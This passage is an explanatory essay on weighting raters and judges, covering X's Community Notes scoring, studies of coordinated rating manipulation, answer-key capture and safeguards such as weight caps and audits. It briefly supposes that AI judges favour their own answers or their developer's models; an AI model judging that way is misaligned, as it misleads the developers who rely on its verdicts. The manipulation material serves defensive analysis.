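The rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful, with 0.5 for somewhat helpful added later. The term μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient rater u is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n, so their product is positive when the two match. The note's helpfulness score is i_n, which is what remains of the rating after the other terms are accounted for. X usually shows a note only if this score is at least 0.40.

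The system infers each person's viewpoint from ratings alone, without data on their politics. It represents each viewpoint as a single number, which usually corresponds to political orientation. It finds the values that best predict all the ratings together, so people who rate the same notes in the same way get similar viewpoints. A penalty on large values is five times stronger for the helpfulness scores than for the viewpoints, so the algorithm explains as much as it can by viewpoint first.

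Suppose eight raters with a viewpoint of −0.5 call a note helpful and two raters with a viewpoint of +0.5 call it unhelpful, so the note has 80% support. If the raters' viewpoints are fixed and everyone is equally lenient, the note's score is found by drawing a line through the ratings, taking its height at viewpoint 0, and subtracting μ. The height is 0.5, so with a typical μ of 0.17 the score is 0.33, even before the penalty, and X doesn't show the note. Having eighty supporters at −0.5 instead of eight wouldn't change this. If the two raters at +0.5 also found the note helpful, the score would be 0.83 before the penalty.

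The system also screens raters for helpfulness, measured by agreement with the outcome. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* explains that a rater's votes count in the second round of scoring only if at least 66% of their eligible ratings matched the notes' eventual status. Other conditions include at least ten ratings and, for people who write notes, a good enough record as a writer. In the original data, these filters removed about half of the raters.

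To stop people from copying the result, X counts only ratings from the first 48 hours, before it publishes the data, and normally only those made before the note got its first verdict. This prevents one kind of gaming but doesn't make the standard independent, because the raters as a group still determine the outcome used to judge which of them are reliable.

### When a minority can hide notes

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested what happens when some raters act in bad faith. They ran X's published algorithm on simulated data, so they knew which notes were actually helpful. The data had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. The bad raters rated unhelpful notes normally but marked down helpful ones.

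When bad raters targeted only notes with one political slant, they began to have an effect once they made up about 5% of all raters. At about 20%, they hid every helpful note on that side but did not affect notes on the other side. The share of bad raters needed to hide 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

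Bad raters who marked down every helpful note could do even more damage. The screening worked well while they were rare, but it failed when they made up about 12% of raters, and none of the notes the algorithm then published were helpful. By that point, the bad raters had changed enough verdicts to look reliable. The three-judge example has the same problem, except that here no single rater has much weight.

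The percentages may make such an attack sound easier than it is. The real data had about 1.15 million raters, so even 5% would be nearly 58,000 people. But the simulation spread bad raters across all notes at random, whereas real ones can concentrate on a few posts and make up a large share of the raters there. Even with no bad raters and no polarisation, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of the helpful notes in the simulation.

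A small group seems to have influenced real notes. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on posts they wanted to protect, and an unusually high share of notes disappeared from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. It is unclear who ran the five accounts.

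It is hard to tell how many of those notes would have disappeared anyway. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that 30.2% of 43,782 displayed notes later lost their helpful status. Once a note appeared, people who usually agreed with its writer rated it more positively, and people who usually disagreed rated it more negatively. Chuai and colleagues estimate that this reaction, especially from opponents, contributes substantially to the disappearances. Many of these raters may have been sincere, so a developer can't treat every pattern that looks coordinated as fraud.

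### Lifting weak notes, and the fixes

An attack can also work in the other direction. The algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so a group can build up rating histories that make its members look politically diverse, and then all support the same note. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many extra ratings this would take, using X's real data without changing live notes. Fewer than ten would have been enough for the attack to succeed on up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores. The figure was 7.0% when the estimate allowed only the range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts had reached, and zero for notes that had already scored low enough to count as unhelpful.

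These figures cover only the core formula. They don't account for X's other defences or the honest ratings that a newly visible note attracts. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but also have an interest in it looking secure.

X looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns and can remove their votes. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and asks for more ratings if a note then scores too low. Finally, it requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, though this does little against a group whose accounts already appear to be on both sides.

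As part of the study, X added another check that recalculates each note's score using only ratings it had requested from contributors. If this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't show the note. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate, so if X asked a random 1% of raters, a group would need about a hundred times as many accounts to have the same influence on the check.

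As Selvam and colleagues describe it, this check can only stop a note from appearing, not protect a good note that a group is trying to hide. They also acknowledge that some defences, such as a higher threshold, slow the system down, and that stricter identity checks would exclude honest contributors.

Community Notes already misses many false claims. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that the company NewsGuard found no visible note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the 2026 midterm elections. A note may be missing because nobody wrote one or because too few people rated it, so this isn't evidence of manipulation. Notes can also fail to win enough agreement to appear. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), by Renée DiResta, a researcher who built an AI note writer, describes several notes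 correcting claims of a rigged ballot count in Los Angeles that failed for this reason.

Requiring agreement from both sides makes sense if the purpose is to publish only notes that a divided public will trust. It is a poor way to settle a question of fact when one side is wrong. A developer who has an answer key should use that instead. The developer can also get the benefit of X's newest check with almost no extra effort by assigning preference pairs to annotators at random rather than letting them choose.

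### Control of the answer key

Gold questions prevent judges from setting their own standard, but they let whoever writes the questions set it instead. This creates a risk of capture, in which someone controls the weights for their own ends. Honest mistakes in the answer key can have a similar effect.

Suppose a company writes 100 gold questions about medicines, and its answer key relies on an outdated dose limit for 10 of them. An annotator who knows every correct answer scores 90. Another annotator believes the outdated limit and gets 5 other questions wrong, but scores 95. Their log-odds weights are 2.20 and 2.94, so the less accurate annotator gets more weight. If the same author wrote more gold questions, the company would only become more confident in the wrong ranking.

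Community Notes has no official answer key, but X runs the scoring system and now writes many of the notes too. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Community Notes team's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. Human contributors still rate the notes to decide which are shown, and the AI writer must use the same public interface and rules as its competitors. The scoring code and ratings are also public, so outsiders can look for favouritism, but X still has a conflict of interest.

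Past ratings also affect which AI writers are admitted. A new AI writer has to pass several checks on its 50 most recent test notes, and one check uses a model trained on how contributors rated earlier notes. This is a sensible way to keep out poor writers, but a writer whose notes are good in an unfamiliar way could fail before any person has rated them.

### Skilled judges with something to gain

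A good score on gold questions shows that a judge can find the right answer, but not that the judge will report it when a different answer would be more profitable. Suppose a pharmacist is right 95% of the time, except on products made by her employer, where she always votes for the answer that favours the company. If 5% of the questions are about those products and the company's answer is right half the time, her overall accuracy falls only to about 93%. A test of 100 random gold questions couldn't reliably detect the difference.

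The annotator's vote on her employer's products contains no information, so its weight should be zero instead of the usual 2.94. The developer could test her with hidden gold questions about those products, but she might recognise them as tests and answer honestly. It is safer to exclude her from all questions about those products, and to exclude AI judges from comparisons that involve their own answers or their developer's models.

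### What the safeguards cost

Hidden gold questions work only while judges can't recognise them. Suppose an annotator who is right 60% of the time has already seen half of the gold questions and remembers the answers. Their score on the gold questions rises to 80%, which raises their log-odds weight from 0.41 to 1.39. Replacing the questions regularly prevents this, but it takes expert time, and a new set may be harder or easier than the last one. The developer can keep some old questions in each set to compare the sets' difficulty, but judges may remember those questions.

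A cap on weights limits the damage a single judge can do. Take a panel with one judge at 95% accuracy and two at 60%. The best rule lets the first judge decide alone. A cap that allows the other two to outvote that judge lowers the panel's accuracy from 95% to 81.6%, a large loss if the 95% score is right. If someone has bribed the judge to give the wrong answer every time, the cap raises accuracy from 0 to 36%. On these figures, the cap improves expected accuracy only if the chance of such a complete takeover is above about 27%. Caps therefore make more sense on large panels, where several strong judges can replace the influence that one of them loses.

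A minimum weight gives judges with bad scores some influence, in case the scores are wrong. How much accuracy this loses depends on how many such judges there are. In the earlier panel of three experts at 95% and 98 people who answer at random, a minimum weight of 0.1 would leave accuracy at about 99%, but a minimum of 0.5 would reduce it to about 92%. It would usually be better to give weak judges no weight but keep sending them gold questions. They can then earn their influence back without affecting verdicts in the meantime, though the developer has to pay for work it doesn't use.

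Old scores should expire because people's habits change and providers update their models. X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day based on its results over the previous 14 days. Miller and colleagues explain that a writer with a success rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day and one with 20% may submit 500. (The success rate is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total.) However, a short window makes scores noisier. If a judge answers 20 gold questions a month and gets 90% right, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points over a year and about 9 over two months.

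An unweighted audit can reveal entrenchment that doesn't show up in the weighted scores. Recalculating stored votes with equal weights takes very little work, and experts then need to check only a sample of the questions on which the two rules disagree. In the first three-judge example, the two rules would disagree on 21% of questions, and the simple majority would be right on 70% of those. Checking 50 of them would probably be enough to show that the deciding judge's weight was reducing accuracy.

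Such a check can't find mistakes that both rules make, so the developer also needs people outside the panel to judge a random sample of all the questions. *Birdwatch* reports a similar audit, a survey of nearly 16,000 Twitter users who weren't contributors. People of different political affiliations found the notes chosen by the algorithm more helpful than those a supermajority vote would have chosen. An audit of that size is expensive, so a developer can run it only occasionally.

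Finally, people whose work the scores affect should not write the gold questions or calculate the weights. This may be difficult in a small speciality, where the few people qualified to write the questions may also be the best annotators. They could write questions for one another, but friends or rivals might then decide each other's weights. Paying an outside group costs more, and the developer still chooses the group. Publishing the method and the votes lets others check for favouritism, as X's data did for most of the studies above, but it also lets attackers predict the scores. A developer can avoid part of this trade-off by publishing the scoring rule and old gold questions and showing the current questions only to an independent auditor.
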